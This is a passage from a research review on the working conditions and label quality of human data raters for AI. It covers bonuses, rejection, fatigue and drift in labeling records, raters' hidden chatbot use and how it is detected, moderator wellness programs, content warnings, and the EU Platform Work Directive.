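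Accuracy takes time. People with the bonus spent 3.14 seconds on each image, compared with 2.47 seconds for people without it. At a fixed price per image, slowing down that much would reduce a rater's hourly pay by 21%. A bonus has to make up for this loss before it gives a rater any reason to be careful.

Pay can also affect who does the work. Kazai, Kamps and Milic-Frayling, in *An Analysis of Human Factors and Label Accuracy in Crowdsourcing Relevance Judgments*, varied the pay, effort and qualifications for MTurk tasks that produced 19,200 labels. They warn that workers choose which tasks to accept, so each set of conditions attracts a different group. If a better-paid task gets better labels, the money might have made people more careful or attracted people who were careful already. In the second case, raising current raters' pay would change little. Laux and colleagues assigned the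 bonus at random to people who had already joined, so the small effect they found is easier to attribute to the money.

### Bonuses for preference comparisons

Two papers from 2025 apply these ideas to preference comparisons, but neither varies pay in an experiment. In *How Humans Help LLMs*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) mainly develop a mathematical model of bonuses. They argue that expert checks work poorly because raters have different preferences, and propose checking whether raters agree with themselves instead.

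In *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025) ran an experiment with 90 raters on Prolific. All the raters could earn a bonus, and only the type of check differed. Some checks were obvious instructions, such as "Please select the first option." Others were ordinary comparisons with a fairly certain answer. Raters who passed every check were more accurate on the rest of the work than raters who failed at least one. This gap was larger for the ordinary comparisons, so they were better at identifying careful raters. The researchers suggest that the ordinary comparisons also influenced raters' behavior more, but the gap could be larger even if the checks did not change how anyone worked.

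The way the researchers chose the checks also has a drawback. They used the comparisons that a reward model was most certain about. On most of six datasets, the model's answers matched human choices on more than 90% of the most certain tenth of items. People disagreed with the model on the rest, so a bonus that depends on those items could penalize honest raters. The researchers recommend that human experts review the selection, which would remove some of these items.

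Their mathematical model also explains why adding more checks may help less than a developer expects. Suppose raters earn a bonus for scoring 80%. With a handful of checks, luck plays a large part, and a careful rater could easily fail. With hundreds, a rater who is 90% accurate is almost certain to pass and can afford to relax. As the number of checks (n) grows, raters who want to save effort will move closer to the pass mark, where luck matters again. For a worker whose effort stays the same, the role of luck shrinks exponentially as n grows. For one who adjusts, the variance of the pass-or-fail result shrinks only in proportion to

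1 / √(n log n)

Increasing the number of checks from 25 to 100 would then reduce it by a little under 60%. In the model, raters know the pass mark and can choose their accuracy quite precisely. Few real raters can do this, since many never learn why they failed a check.

### How workers react to rejection

On MTurk, the employer alone decides whether to accept finished work, and workers earn nothing for rejected work. A rejection can also shut them out of future jobs, because employers often exclude anyone whose approval rate is below a cutoff. If the cutoff is 97%, a worker with 970 approvals out of 1,000 falls below it after one rejection and needs 33 approvals in a row to get back to it. If the cutoff is 99%, a worker with 990 approvals out of 1,000 needs 99.

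Edixhoven, Qiu and colleagues (2021), in *Improving Reactions to Rejection in Crowdsourcing through Self-Reflection*, tested whether self-reflection could make rejection less painful. They recruited 460 MTurk workers and rejected those who did not reach a reasonable level of accuracy. One group answered questions about their own performance and the fairness of the task before hearing the decision, a second group answered them afterwards, and a third group got no such questions. Rejected workers who had reflected beforehand felt happier and more in control than those who had not reflected.

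The exercise costs little and lets workers report that the instructions were confusing, but it does not restore their pay or approval rate. A company that used it to make unfair rejections easier to accept would not be fixing the rejections themselves. The experiment covered only justified rejections, and workers may be much angrier when they lose pay because the answer key was wrong.

Edixhoven and colleagues measured emotions after the decision but did not test whether workers who felt better later produced better labels. They cite earlier research in which workers in a pleasant mood did better work. This is only weak evidence that improving workers' mood would improve their labels, because people who find a task easy may also be in a better mood. In one of those earlier studies, explaining a rejection by comparing the worker with others did not make workers feel better.

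Workers' accounts suggest that rejection affects which jobs they accept. Huang, Fleisig and Klein (2023), in *Incorporating Worker Perspectives into MTurk Annotation Practices for NLP*, collected 207 survey responses and dropped 59 that were incomplete or looked like spam. Workers were frustrated by automatic or unexplained rejections, and they avoided employers who rejected a lot of work. Careful workers lose more from an arbitrary rejection because they spend longer on each task. A harsh employer may therefore drive them away and then treat the remaining workers' mistakes as a reason to reject more work.

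On average, respondents to the survey wanted at least $13.72 an hour. But one said that extremely high rates make people rush to finish as many tasks as possible before other workers take them all, so higher pay could make labels worse. Employers could prevent the rush by reserving a fixed number of tasks for each worker.

In the survey, 73% of respondents said that bonuses made them try harder, and 49% said the same of higher regular pay. Some trusted bonuses only from employers with good reputations, because an employer can delay a bonus or never pay it. The survey asked for opinions about effort and did not measure accuracy. The respondents may also be unusual, because about 70% said that they earned more on MTurk than they could elsewhere, while earlier research that Huang and colleagues cite put the median MTurk wage at $1.77 an hour.

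Nearly half of the respondents admitted lying about their age, gender or other personal details, often to protect their privacy. This doesn't mean they also lie when they label, but it is a problem for developers who use such details to explain why raters disagree. If many raters gave the wrong age, a difference between older and younger raters may be hard to see.

### Why pay is a poor substitute for job security

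None of these experiments randomly assigned raters to secure or insecure work. Thiel and colleagues came closest when they varied whether people received the cash they had been promised, but breaking a promise about one payment is different from putting someone's livelihood at risk. Huang and colleagues' respondents preferred reliable, reasonable pay to very high pay they might not get, which suggests security matters to them separately from the amount.

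Two jobs can have the same average pay but very different levels of security. Suppose one rater earns $400 every week, and another earns $800 in half of all weeks and nothing in the others. If both need $350 a week for rent and food and have no savings, the first can always cover these expenses, but the second can't in the weeks without income. The two jobs would look identical in an experiment that compares average pay. Most pay experiments also last only minutes or hours, which is too short for the pay scheme to make anyone worry about next month's rent.

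A company could test the effect of job security by guaranteeing a random half of its raters three months of work at their current hours and pay. It would need to keep the tasks and checks the same for everyone, or the secure raters might do better only because they had easier work. If the guarantee also protected raters from dismissal over a few mismatched labels, the company should test that protection separately, since it might make some raters more honest and others less careful.

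Higher pay could even strengthen the incentive to guess, because it gives raters more to lose from a mismatch. In the earlier example of a job worth $80, doubling the pay would double the advantage of guessing from 36 cents per item to 72. Greater security, such as a guarantee that raters won't lose the job for honest disagreement, would reduce that advantage even if the pay stayed the same.

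## Labeling records as evidence of fatigue, drift and hidden AI use

Labeling software usually stores who gave each label and when. These records cover weeks or months of ordinary paid work, far longer than most experiments, and researchers can study them without asking the rater anything. Timestamps show how fast someone worked, how long they kept going and whether they worked in the middle of the night. If an item appears twice, researchers can check whether the rater gave the same answer. Long sequences of identical labels may mean that the rater had stopped reading. All of these patterns can also have innocent explanations. For example, a rater who speeds up may be bored, but may also have become good at the task.

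### Falling agreement in a Setswana project

*Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (Abdulmumin, Matloga and colleagues, 2026) analyzes 3,565 tweets in Setswana, a language of South Africa and Botswana. Three students who were native speakers labeled each tweet as positive, negative, neutral, mixed or indeterminate. They started with a training batch of 65 tweets, then labeled seven batches of about 500. The university paid them by the hour, so they did not earn more by rushing.

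Kappa for the whole project was 0.76, excellent by the convention the researchers used, but it fell from 0.92 in the first full batch to 0.60 in the last. This version of kappa assumes that people choosing among five labels would agree one time in five by chance, so any two students agreed on about 94% of tweets in the first full batch and 68% in the last. More than half of the drop came between the fourth and fifth batches. The overall figure doesn't show that the last three batches were much less reliable.

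The students' runs of identical labels also grew longer, from an average of 1.4–1.5 labels in training to 1.7–1.9 in the last two batches. The increase was clearest for two of the three students. Abdulmumin and colleagues interpret this as a sign that the students were labeling on autopilot. However, runs also get longer when one label becomes more common. If tweets arrive in random order, the average run is 1 / (1 − S), where S is the sum of the squared shares of each label. With the final mix of labels in this dataset, an attentive student's runs would average about 1.6 labels. If a student called 60% of tweets neutral, 30% negative and 10% positive, the average would be 1.85 without any autopilot.

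Speed was a poor warning sign. The typical time between labels fell from about 20 seconds to under nine, but most of that drop came early, while agreement was still high. Agreement fell sharply later, after the students' pace had leveled off. The students also took about as long on tweets where all three agreed as on tweets where they disagreed.

The best predictor was the time between the first and last student's label for the same tweet.

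| Time between first and last label | Tweets | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Under a minute | 901 | 0.98 |
| 1 to 60 minutes | 120 | 0.80 |
| 1 hour to 1 day | 386 | 0.80 |
| More than a day | 2,148 | 0.65 |

Moving every tweet from the top row to the bottom row would lower kappa by 33 points, about as much as it actually fell. But a student's label can't get worse just because a colleague labeled the tweet last week, so the gap must reflect something else.

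### Why fatigue is only one explanation

Much of this is consistent with fatigue. Long runs became more common from the fifth batch onward, when agreement was falling fastest, and Abdulmumin and colleagues conclude that the students had become less engaged. But they did not ask the students how tired they were, and the dataset has no repeated items or independent answer key that could show whose labels had changed.

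The students may also have worked together at first. At nine to 20 seconds a tweet, three people can stay within a minute of each other for hundreds of tweets only if they start at the same time and keep the same pace. The researchers think working at the same time gave the students similar energy levels and a similar view of borderline cases. The software hid their labels from one another, but if they were in the same room, they could have discussed the tweets. In that case, the early agreement was artificially high, and the agreement of 0.65 on tweets labeled days apart is closer to their agreement when working alone.

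The students' understanding of the rules could also have drifted. Most disagreements were about whether a tweet was negative or neutral, and Setswana political commentary is often indirect or ironic, which makes the two hard to tell apart. Each student may have gradually settled on a different boundary. If so, they would need to discuss the rules, since rest would not help.

Another possible explanation is the university calendar. The fifth batch coincided with tests and assignment deadlines, and the last one stretched over a month at the end of the semester. Busy students would have spread their labeling over more days, which increases the gaps. They may also have been exhausted from studying rather than from labeling. Since the gaps grew as the project went on, it is hard to separate their effect from that of exams, boredom or anything else that changed between March and May.

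Harder tweets seem less likely to have caused the drop in agreement. Agreement was almost the same for short and long tweets, and for tweets that were easy or hard for a language-identification program to recognize as Setswana, but neither test measures irony. A change of staff can also lower agreement. In *Automatic Evaluation of Mental Health Stigma in Online Communication* (2026), agreement fell to 39% in the third round, mainly because a new annotator rarely agreed with the two who had stayed. This does not explain the drop for the Setswana tweets, because the same three students worked on them throughout.

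### Time of day and long sessions at Microsoft

*The Crowd is Made of People*, an earlier study by Thomas, Kazai and colleagues (2022), had far more data. It used ratings that Microsoft had collected to evaluate its search engine, Bing. Trained raters scored how good a web page was for a given search, on a scale the researchers converted to 0–100. The raters were paid by the hour and had to pass regular audits.

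Scores were up to 3.8 points below average in the early hours of the morning and up to 2.7 points above it during the day. The analysis allowed for differences between raters, so the pattern isn't just due to stricter people working at night. Two versions of a search engine typically differ by only a few points, so if night-shift raters scored one version and daytime raters scored the other, the time of day could determine which looked better. The same effect could mislead developers who compare chatbots by average rating.

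Scores also rose by about 1.1 points for each hour a rater kept working, and they became less varied as raters spent less time on each page. Thomas and colleagues think tired raters found it easier to assume that a page was good than to check it. That is plausible, but at night scores fell as sessions went on, which tiredness alone does not obviously explain.

The first score in a session influenced the next few, an effect known as anchoring. If a rater started with "perfect", later pages in that session were 47% more likely than usual to get "perfect". The chance of repeating the first score was highest on the second page and fell until about the tenth, then leveled off. An annotator interviewed for *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025) described the opposite effect. After several subjective texts in a row, they felt they started looking for objectivity and rated the next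 texts as more objective. A label can therefore depend on earlier items even when the rater is rested.

Most of these results show that scores changed, not necessarily that they became less accurate. The daytime scores could be too generous, for example. The researchers did compare labels with gold questions when they studied task switching, using more than 300 million small tasks of many kinds. For each additional type of task a rater did in a day, accuracy was about 0.3% lower. Switching may distract raters, but they also switch when the platform blocks them for poor work, so the poor work may have come first.

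### Whether raters repeat their own labels

Repeated items allow a more direct test. In *Temporal and Second Language Influence on Intra-Annotator Agreement and Stability*, Abercrombie, Hovy and Prabhakaran (2023) had people label hate speech more than once, in English and German. Raters repeated their own labels much less reliably than most projects assume. The researchers did not find that labels were less stable when the language changed, although they had expected this because people often find insults milder in a second language.

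The later experiment in *Consistency is Key* got very similar results. Workers labeling offensive language matched their own labels from two weeks earlier 74.4% of the time. If each worker has a settled opinion and each label departs from it at random with probability f, two yes-or-no labels match with probability (1 − f)² + f². Under that assumption, a match rate of 74.4% implies that about 15% of labels differ from the worker's own opinion. The share is probably lower for less contentious material.

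The workers had no particular reason to be more tired the second time, so inconsistency is not in itself a sign of fatigue. Consistency also depends on memory, since people who see an item again after ten minutes may remember what they clicked. *Consistency is Key* cites one study in which consistency fell steadily as the interval between labelings grew from a week to a month, and another in which it fell over intervals of minutes to days.

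To test for fatigue, a company would need to vary how tired raters are while keeping the interval between their two labels of the same item about the same. It could show some items in the first hour of Monday's shift and again in the first hour of Wednesday's, and others in the first hour on Monday and the last hour on Wednesday. If raters repeated fewer of their labels in the second set, the long shift would be a likely reason. Few existing records would allow this comparison. Of the 56 language technology papers that reported self-consistency, 15 didn't give enough information to work out the interval, and most of the others repeated items within a single session.

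The same researchers' experiment did not confirm their hope that self-consistency could also explain disagreements between raters. They reasoned, sensibly, that if raters disagree with each other but repeat their own answers, the item may be a matter of taste, and that if they can't repeat their own answers either, the item may be unclear or the raters may be careless. But when two researchers judged whether each item was subjective, ambiguous or straightforward, their judgments had almost no relationship with how consistently workers had labeled it.

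### Measured, inferred and simulated mood

Several of these papers mention mood and fatigue, but often as a guess about why labels changed. In April 2021, a Bing quality score that normally varied by about 0.1 from day to day dropped by almost 1.5 points. Thomas and colleagues traced the drop to raters in a few countries where a religious festival had just begun. They suggested that some of these raters were tired or hungry, but nobody asked the raters how they felt. The score returned to normal when Microsoft collected new labels. The researchers also noted that their time-of-day pattern resembles daily changes in mood in other studies, such as one of Twitter posts, but those studies measured other people's moods.

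In a master's thesis, *Improving Annotator Selection in Active Learning*, Mortágua (2025) designed a program that decides who should label each item by ranking the available annotators on past accuracy, mood and fatigue. Active learning saves money by asking people to label only the items from which a model would learn most. In tests on five public datasets, including handwritten digits and data on Titanic passengers, the program led to fewer labeling errors than a method that ignored mood and fatigue.

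The annotators in Mortágua's thesis were simulated. Mortágua gave each a daily mood pattern, based on research into morning and evening people, and assumed that each extra point of mood raised accuracy by 6%. In separate tests, simulated fatigue lowered accuracy by 2% or 4%. A program with access to the annotators' moods was therefore almost bound to pick better ones. The thesis shows that such a program could be useful if mood affects accuracy this much, but it provides no new evidence that it does. The experiments with hateful comments and car crashes provide better evidence because they used real people's reports of their emotions.

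None of the labeling records described so far includes a measurement of how raters felt.

| Source | What it records about labels | What it records about wellbeing |
|---|---|---|
| Abdulmumin and colleagues | Agreement, speed and runs | Nothing |
| Thomas and colleagues | Scores, speed, order and some accuracy | Nothing |
| *Consistency is Key* | Repeated labels | Workers declared in advance that the offensive text would not harm them |
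| Mortágua | Simulated labels | Simulated mood and fatigue |

The declaration was a way to protect workers and can't show how anyone felt after reading the text. The records are therefore good evidence that labels change with time and order, but weak evidence that poor wellbeing causes the change.

### How often raters use AI

A rater who secretly copies a chatbot's answer is being dishonest, even if the label is correct. This practice became a serious concern in 2023. In *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work*, Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2023) estimated that about 30% of crowd workers used a language model to summarize text when they weren't told not to. A related estimate for MTurk was 33–46%. These figures still circulate, partly because a journal version of the study appeared in 2025, but they may not apply to other rating tasks, since summarizing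 is a task people like to give a chatbot.

For *A Penny for Your Prompts*, Xu and Malkin (2026) surveyed 250 people about drones and privacy in July and August 2025, and some questions asked for written answers. They suspected AI use in under 10% of responses on Prolific and over 80% on MTurk. Both platforms are popular with researchers, so a single rate for "crowd workers" would be misleading.

The best estimate of hidden AI use so far comes from workers' ChatGPT conversations. In *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated*, Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) studied 408 Prolific workers who used ChatGPT at least weekly and had donated their chat histories. The researchers matched the chats by time with the workers' Prolific records. A language model then judged whether any conversation that overlapped with a task had contributed to an answer.

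Workers used ChatGPT for 7,100 of 712,930 submissions, or 1%, and the rate did not clearly change between December 2022 and February 2026. About 68% of the workers used it at least once, but 21 people accounted for 64% of the cases, averaging about 217 each. A developer with thousands of raters might hardly notice one such person, but in a project with ten raters who do equal amounts of work, one who copies every answer would supply 10% of the labels.

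Of the AI-assisted submissions, 53% involved choices, ratings or exact answers, and 55% involved personal matters such as preferences or evaluations. Preference comparisons fall into both categories. So people also use AI on tasks that don't require them to write something.

The 1% figure could be too low, because three-quarters of the workers also used other AI services more than once a month, and the researchers had no records of that use. It could also be too high for Prolific as a whole, where some people rarely use AI. The count includes help that the task allowed. The conversations also show only what ChatGPT suggested, not what the worker submitted. The rate may differ in paid rating work for an AI developer, since Prolific workers mostly took part in research studies.

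Asking people directly is less reliable. In a separate survey of 2,500 Prolific workers, 11% said they had ever used AI on a study. A second method, in which people reported only how many statements on a list were true, gave an estimate of 14%. About 63% of those surveyed used ChatGPT weekly. If 68% of those weekly users had used it on a study, as in the chat histories, then at least 43% of everyone surveyed would have done so. The gap may arise partly because the workers who donated their histories had done more studies, but many people probably also forget or hide their AI use.

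### Detection methods and their errors

Most researchers can't see chat histories, so they have to rely on clues. *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 155 researchers, 100 of whom had collected written answers from crowd workers. Of these 100, 44 had noticed AI use, most often because of a typical AI writing style or unusually fast work. Both clues can mislead, since some people write like a chatbot, and the Setswana students more than doubled their speed in a project where nobody reported using AI. Even so, 39% of those who noticed AI use rejected the work.

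Keystroke records are more informative. Someone who leaves the page and then pastes in three polished paragraphs probably didn't write them there. Asher, Gold and colleagues used such records to look for AI use among 928 Prolific participants in *Chatbots Are Undermining Crowdsourced Research in the Behavioral Sciences* (2026). However, a rater might paste text from their own notes, and someone who retypes a chatbot's answer from a phone leaves no pasted text. Xu and Malkin acknowledge that they could not confirm which suspected answers came from AI.

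Researchers can also hide a question in a web page's code so that an AI program will answer it but a person won't see it. This check can wrongly flag people who didn't use AI. *Recognising, Anticipating, and Mitigating LLM Pollution of Online Behavioural Research* (2025) warns that browser extensions and simplified reading modes may reveal the hidden text. Raters with disabilities may be especially likely to use such tools.

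Even a fairly accurate detector produces many false positives when AI use is rare. Suppose that 1% of 1,000 submissions involve AI, and that a detector catches 90% of those but wrongly flags 5% of the rest. It would flag about 59 submissions, about 50 of which would not involve AI. Companies should therefore respond to a flag by reviewing more of the person's work, not by refusing to pay.

Preference labels are harder to check because a click on "reply A" has no writing style. Zhang, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth*, propose comparing raters with one another and with an AI model:

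1. The developer asks a model to label the items and groups them by its answers.
2. Within each group, the developer measures how often two raters agree on the same item.
3. The developer subtracts how often their labels match when each comes from a different item in that group.

Suppose a model calls 100 comments harmful. Two honest raters each consider 20 of them harmless, including 15 of the same ones, so they agree on 90% of the comments. One rater's answer on one comment matches the other's answer on a different comment 68% of the time. The score is the difference between these rates, 0.90 − 0.68 = 0.22. A third rater, who copies the model, calls all 100 harmful and so matches an honest rater 80% of the time whether the comments are the same or different. The third rater's score is therefore zero.

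The method rewards raters for noticing things that the model missed. An ordinary agreement score could reward two cheaters who copy the same model, because they would make the same mistakes. But the method would also give a score close to zero to an honest rater who happens to share the model's opinions. Zhang and colleagues tested the method on real datasets with simulated cheaters. It works best if the developer guesses which model the cheaters used. A rater who strategically changes some of the copied answers would be harder to catch.

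### Whether time pressure or low pay causes AI use

These studies don't show that time pressure or low pay makes raters use AI, because none of them randomly assigned deadlines or hourly pay. Xu and Malkin compared five-minute and ten-minute surveys on Prolific and found that length had little effect, but both versions paid $15 an hour. They paid $1.25 for the five-minute version on both Prolific and MTurk, so the pay for that task can't explain why suspected AI use was so much higher on MTurk, although workers there may earn less overall.

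Sehgal and colleagues found more AI use on tasks with higher rewards, even after controlling for task length. Tasks that pay more may also be harder, so this doesn't show that better pay encourages cheating. AI use was also more common on longer tasks, but people who completed more submissions a day were no more likely to use it, which is weak evidence against a heavy workload being the cause. Habit was a stronger predictor, as the odds of AI use roughly doubled with each standard-deviation increase in daily ChatGPT use.

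There is better evidence that instructions and convenience affect whether workers use AI. In the 2023 experiment, asking workers not to use it, or making it harder to use, for example by disabling copy and paste, cut the estimated rate by about half. Xu and Malkin found no suspected AI use among the 50 Prolific workers they asked to avoid it. On MTurk, disabling copy and paste made the answers worse.

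Workers in the chat-history study seldom faced consequences for using AI. Researchers approved 99.6% of the AI-assisted submissions, including all 60 that had a payment decision and came from tasks whose instructions clearly banned AI. Raters whose employers track and dismiss them may behave differently. The retail expert who turned to chatbots after her target times shrank is still the clearest example of time pressure leading to AI use. The chat-history study can't show whether her experience is common, because it has no record of whether workers felt rushed, tired or worried about money.

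## Evaluations of workplace protections

Employers have tried to protect people from distressing work by training them to cope with it and warning them about it. Researchers have evaluated some of these efforts, mostly by asking workers how they feel, and very few have checked the workers' labels. The main exceptions are experiments with tools that blur images or reword comments, which change only what workers see.

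### A resilience program at TaskUs

TaskUs, an outsourcing company that employs content moderators, runs a training program to help them withstand disturbing material. The sessions take place during paid shift time and cover themes such as calming the nervous system, teamwork and the benefits of music. Savio, Balammal and colleagues (2025), in *Longitudinal comparison of psychological outcomes of professional content moderators*, followed 311 moderators who had access to the program. All the researchers worked for TaskUs, though they did not deliver the sessions or manage the moderators.

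The study's "18 months" is the period from May 2022 to November 2023, when the company surveyed moderators every six months. The researchers then grouped the answers by how long each person had worked there. The last of the three time points covers people with 11 to 16 months in the job, so the study did not follow anyone through 18 months of moderation. The table shows average scores for the 131 moderators who answered at all three points.

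| Measure (possible range) | 0–3 months in the job | 5–10 months | 11–16 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secondary traumatic stress (10–50) | 20.19 | 20.44 | 21.16 |
| Burnout (10–50) | 16.85 | 17.66 | 18.02 |
| Satisfaction from helping others (10–50) | 45.18 | 44.56 | 43.63 |
| Resilience (0–40) | 35.74 | 35.14 | 34.87 |

The rise in secondary traumatic stress could be due to chance. Between the first and last time points, burnout rose, and satisfaction and resilience fell. These three changes were statistically significant but small (0.26 standard deviations or less). The paper's abstract describes a "decline" in all three, which could mislead readers into thinking burnout improved.

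General stress may have changed more. It averaged 11.95 out of 40 among 110 newcomers and 15.07 among the 131 longest-serving moderators, a gap of about 0.37 standard deviations. Savio and colleagues did not test this gap because the company added the stress questionnaire late and no one had answered it at both time points. The two groups may also have differed in ways other than length of service.

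Savio and colleagues interpret the stable trauma scores as a sign that the program protects moderators, but they acknowledge that they can't show this because they had no comparison group. They argue that it would be unethical to withhold support from people at known risk. That is a fair objection to a group with no support, but the company could compare two versions of the program, as the researchers suggest. It could also introduce a new version one office at a time, so nobody loses the support they already have.

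Hiring could explain some of the good scores, because TaskUs screens applicants with a psychological test meant to predict who will cope with the work. The researchers note that their moderators were more resilient than ambulance workers and US combat troops in other studies, but the moderators already had resilience scores above 35 in their first three months.

Another problem is dropout, as 180 of the 311 moderators (58%) have no third survey. Some may have quit, while others joined too late to reach the third survey or chose not to answer it, and the researchers could not tell which. The published averages imply that these 180 people had an average burnout score of 19.4 at the second survey, compared with 17.7 for those who also answered the third. That difference is larger than the total rise in burnout in the table. The sample also leaves out anyone who quit before the second survey,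 when new moderators may be finding out that they can't bear the job.

The study did not measure the accuracy of moderators' decisions. Savio and colleagues recommend that future studies record sick leave and resignations, but do not mention accuracy.

### Why moderators judge wellness programs differently

The African moderators in Abdelkadir and colleagues' study considered their companies' wellness programs inadequate, but the moderators Spence and DeMarco surveyed viewed theirs more favorably.

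These results don't necessarily conflict, because the programs differed. TaskUs gave moderators paid time to attend, and 80–90% of them did. Some of the African moderators distrusted their counselors, which would discourage people from using even an excellent service.

The studies also sampled different groups. The two company surveys covered only current staff, while most of the African moderators had left their jobs, some perhaps because the support had not helped them enough.

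The TaskUs questionnaires measured moderators' symptoms, not whether they thought the program was good enough. A moderator whose symptoms stay the same for a year might still call a program inadequate because it does nothing about quotas or pay. An independent team could resolve some of this uncertainty by asking current and former employees of the same company about both.

### Why task designers leave out warnings

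A warning tells raters what a task involves before they accept it. In *Locating Risk*, Qian, Shaw and colleagues (2025) interviewed 23 people who design crowdwork tasks such as labeling hate speech or trying to provoke a model into violent replies. Sixteen worked in industry and seven at universities. Some wrote explicit warnings, and one gave workers a helpline number. Others only hinted at the content, for example by listing "toxicity" as a keyword.

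Designers had several reasons for telling workers little about sensitive material. One assumed that crowdworkers had already seen such material on the internet. Several worried that a warning about prejudice might prime people to find more of it. Others feared that detailed warnings would discourage workers and delay the project. One chose not to limit a task to people who had agreed to see sensitive material, because the project needed raters who would react to it.

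Designers also faced few consequences for leaving warnings out. One said their company had guidelines but would not discipline anyone for ignoring them. All the academics said their ethics boards had exempted their projects from the stricter rules for research on people.

Designers may also not find out about the harm. One noted that their platform showed its feedback form only at the end of a task, so workers who left early because they were upset never saw it. Another had stopped asking for feedback because they believed workers exaggerate. A third asked for feedback, and a worker told them the task had given him PTSD.

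Some designers thought that warnings improve the data. One recalled seeing more short, vague answers when the warning was inadequate. This single recollection is the closest the interviews come to evidence on label quality. The fear that warnings prime raters has little support so far, and Qian and colleagues note that few studies have looked for harmful effects of warnings on data.

### What workers want from a warning

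In a second study, *Worker Discretion Advised*, Qian, Suh and colleagues (2025) held separate design sessions with 15 task designers, 11 crowdworkers and three platform employees. Participants described their own experiences and then criticized mock-ups of warnings and filters. The study collected opinions and did not test whether any design made workers feel better or label more accurately.

Workers wanted specific warnings, such as a description of what the images show. They disagreed about filters that hide whole categories of tasks, because some feared losing income and preferred to decide case by case. Filters also depend on designers labeling their tasks correctly. Some designers understood "sensitive" to mean upsetting, but one thought it meant private information about workers. Workers can also misjudge their own limits. One saw a violent fight in a task and only then realized that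 they never wanted to see people getting injured.

A platform employee suggested that warnings give the odds of seeing a certain kind of harmful content, such as 1 in 100. If those odds are for a single item, they could reassure people too much, because someone who labels 200 items has an 87% chance of seeing at least one that is harmful in that way. A better warning would state how many such items to expect in the whole task.

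### How warnings change whose judgments count

A warning can change who takes part. Suppose that 20% of available raters belong to a group that a comment insults, and that 80% of this group would call it harmful, compared with 45% of the other raters. If everyone accepts the task, 52% of the labels will be "harmful". If a warning leads half of the insulted group but only 10% of the others to decline, that share falls to 49%, and the majority label changes to "harmless" even though no rater's opinion has changed.

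The developer could recruit more people from the insulted group or give their labels more weight. This corrects the result only if those who accept label comments the same way as those who decline would have, and the people most hurt by such comments are probably the most likely to decline.

The sample can still be distorted without a warning, because some people may drop out when they see the material and others may stay but rush. Leaving out the warning can also upset people who would have declined. With a warning, the developer can at least count how many people decline and compare them with those who accept.

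A developer could also test for priming separately by sending everyone a detailed warning the day before labeling and letting them decline. A random half of those who accept would read the warning again just before labeling. If that half gave higher harm ratings, the reminder would be the likely reason, since people deterred by the warning would have declined before the split.

Extra pay also affects who accepts the work. Several workers in the design sessions thought $30–50 an hour would be fair, and one reported earning $12.50. Some designers worried that a higher rate would tempt people to accept material they knew would upset them. One proposed paying more without advertising it, but workers would then have to choose without knowing what the job pays. A platform employee suggested offering a choice between one harmful question and several harmless ones for the same money. Raters who are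 short of time or money would have more reason to take the harmful one, so their judgments could be overrepresented in the data where sensitivity to harm matters most.

### Changes to the job itself

Other proposals would change the work or its terms. The table separates what each would change from what researchers have actually measured.

| Protection | What it changes | Evidence so far | Label quality measured? |
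|---|---|---|---|
| Exposure limit | Time spent on disturbing material | Surveys link frequent exposure to distress, but none tested a limit | No |
| Breaks | Time to recover during a shift | Cook and colleagues compared kinds of breaks, but every group had them | Not reported |
| Right to skip or stop | Whether raters must finish an upsetting task | Qian and colleagues collected opinions | No |
| Stable contract | How far ahead raters can count on work | No trial comparing secure and insecure raters | No |
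| Confidential care | Whether managers can learn who sought help | Spence and DeMarco found more distress among moderators who worried about confidentiality | No |

All five are therefore untested recommendations. They are still reasonable, and an employer doesn't need a trial to justify letting someone take a break after watching a video of a murder. Trials would be more useful for working out details, such as how many hours to allow and how to prevent side effects on the labels.

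An exposure limit would spread the same work over more people. If a project needs 1,000 hours of labeling, raters who work eight hours a day would need 125 working days in total, while raters limited to two hours a day would need 500. The developer could hire four times as many raters or give the same raters other tasks for the rest of the day. More raters would bring more points of view, but each would have less practice with the rules. A limit at one company also can't protect someone who has a second distressing job elsewhere, as Michael Asia did.

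Whether raters can afford to stop a task depends on how it pays. One worker in the design sessions had no way to skip parts of a distressing task, so they finished it. Suppose a task pays $5 for 50 items, but only to people who finish. A rater who stops after 30 items gets nothing, but would get $3 if the task paid by the item. Some task designers supported partial payment, and one said they would still use the labels from people who left early. Platforms would also have to make sure that stopping doesn't lower a worker's rating.

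Insecure contracts can undermine the other protections. The Telus worker, for example, feared that opting out might leave them with no tasks. Care can also be hard to keep confidential in small teams. Even if an outside clinic sent the employer only totals, a total for a team of five might reveal who had asked for help.

### The legal position in December 2026

The European Union's Platform Work Directive, adopted in 2024, has the most specific rules on monitoring. Article 7 bans digital labor platforms from using automated systems to process data about a worker's emotional or psychological state, to process private conversations, or to collect data while the worker is neither working nor offering to work. These bans protect self-employed people as well as employees.

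Platforms can still track speed and accuracy during work. According to Simet and Bacciarelli's *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection* (2026), they must tell workers how automated systems judge their performance, and only a human can decide to suspend or fire someone. Workers can also contest decisions that affect their working conditions (The Brussels Times, *EU pushes nations to redefine gig workers’ status with sweeping new directive*, 2026).

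The ban on emotional data would probably rule out a program that assigns items according to raters' mood and fatigue, like the one Mortágua simulated. It is less likely to prevent independent researchers from giving raters a voluntary questionnaire, because it applies to platforms' automated systems.

Article 12 is more relevant to this research. It forbids platforms from using automated systems in ways that put undue pressure on workers or endanger their mental health. However, it protects only people with an employment relationship, and many raters are officially freelancers. The directive makes it easier for them to claim employee status. If a platform controls their work, the law presumes that they are employees unless the platform proves otherwise.

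The directive covers work done in the EU, wherever the platform is based. A rater in Lisbon who works for an American platform could therefore be covered, but a rater in Nairobi who works for a European one could not. Employees of an outsourcing company may also not be covered if the company isn't a digital labor platform.

Most EU countries have not yet put these rules into national law, and only four of the 27 met the December 2, 2026 deadline (Stawiska, 2026, *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law*). Simet and Bacciarelli counted Italy, Slovakia and Estonia the day before the deadline, and Haász (2026, *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre*) points to Lithuania as the fourth. Eight countries, including Germany and Denmark, had not even published a draft. Until a country acts, workers there generally can't enforce a directive directly against a private company. Older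 laws offer some protection in the meantime. In August 2026, for example, Dutch regulators fined Uber €825 million for firing drivers through automated systems.

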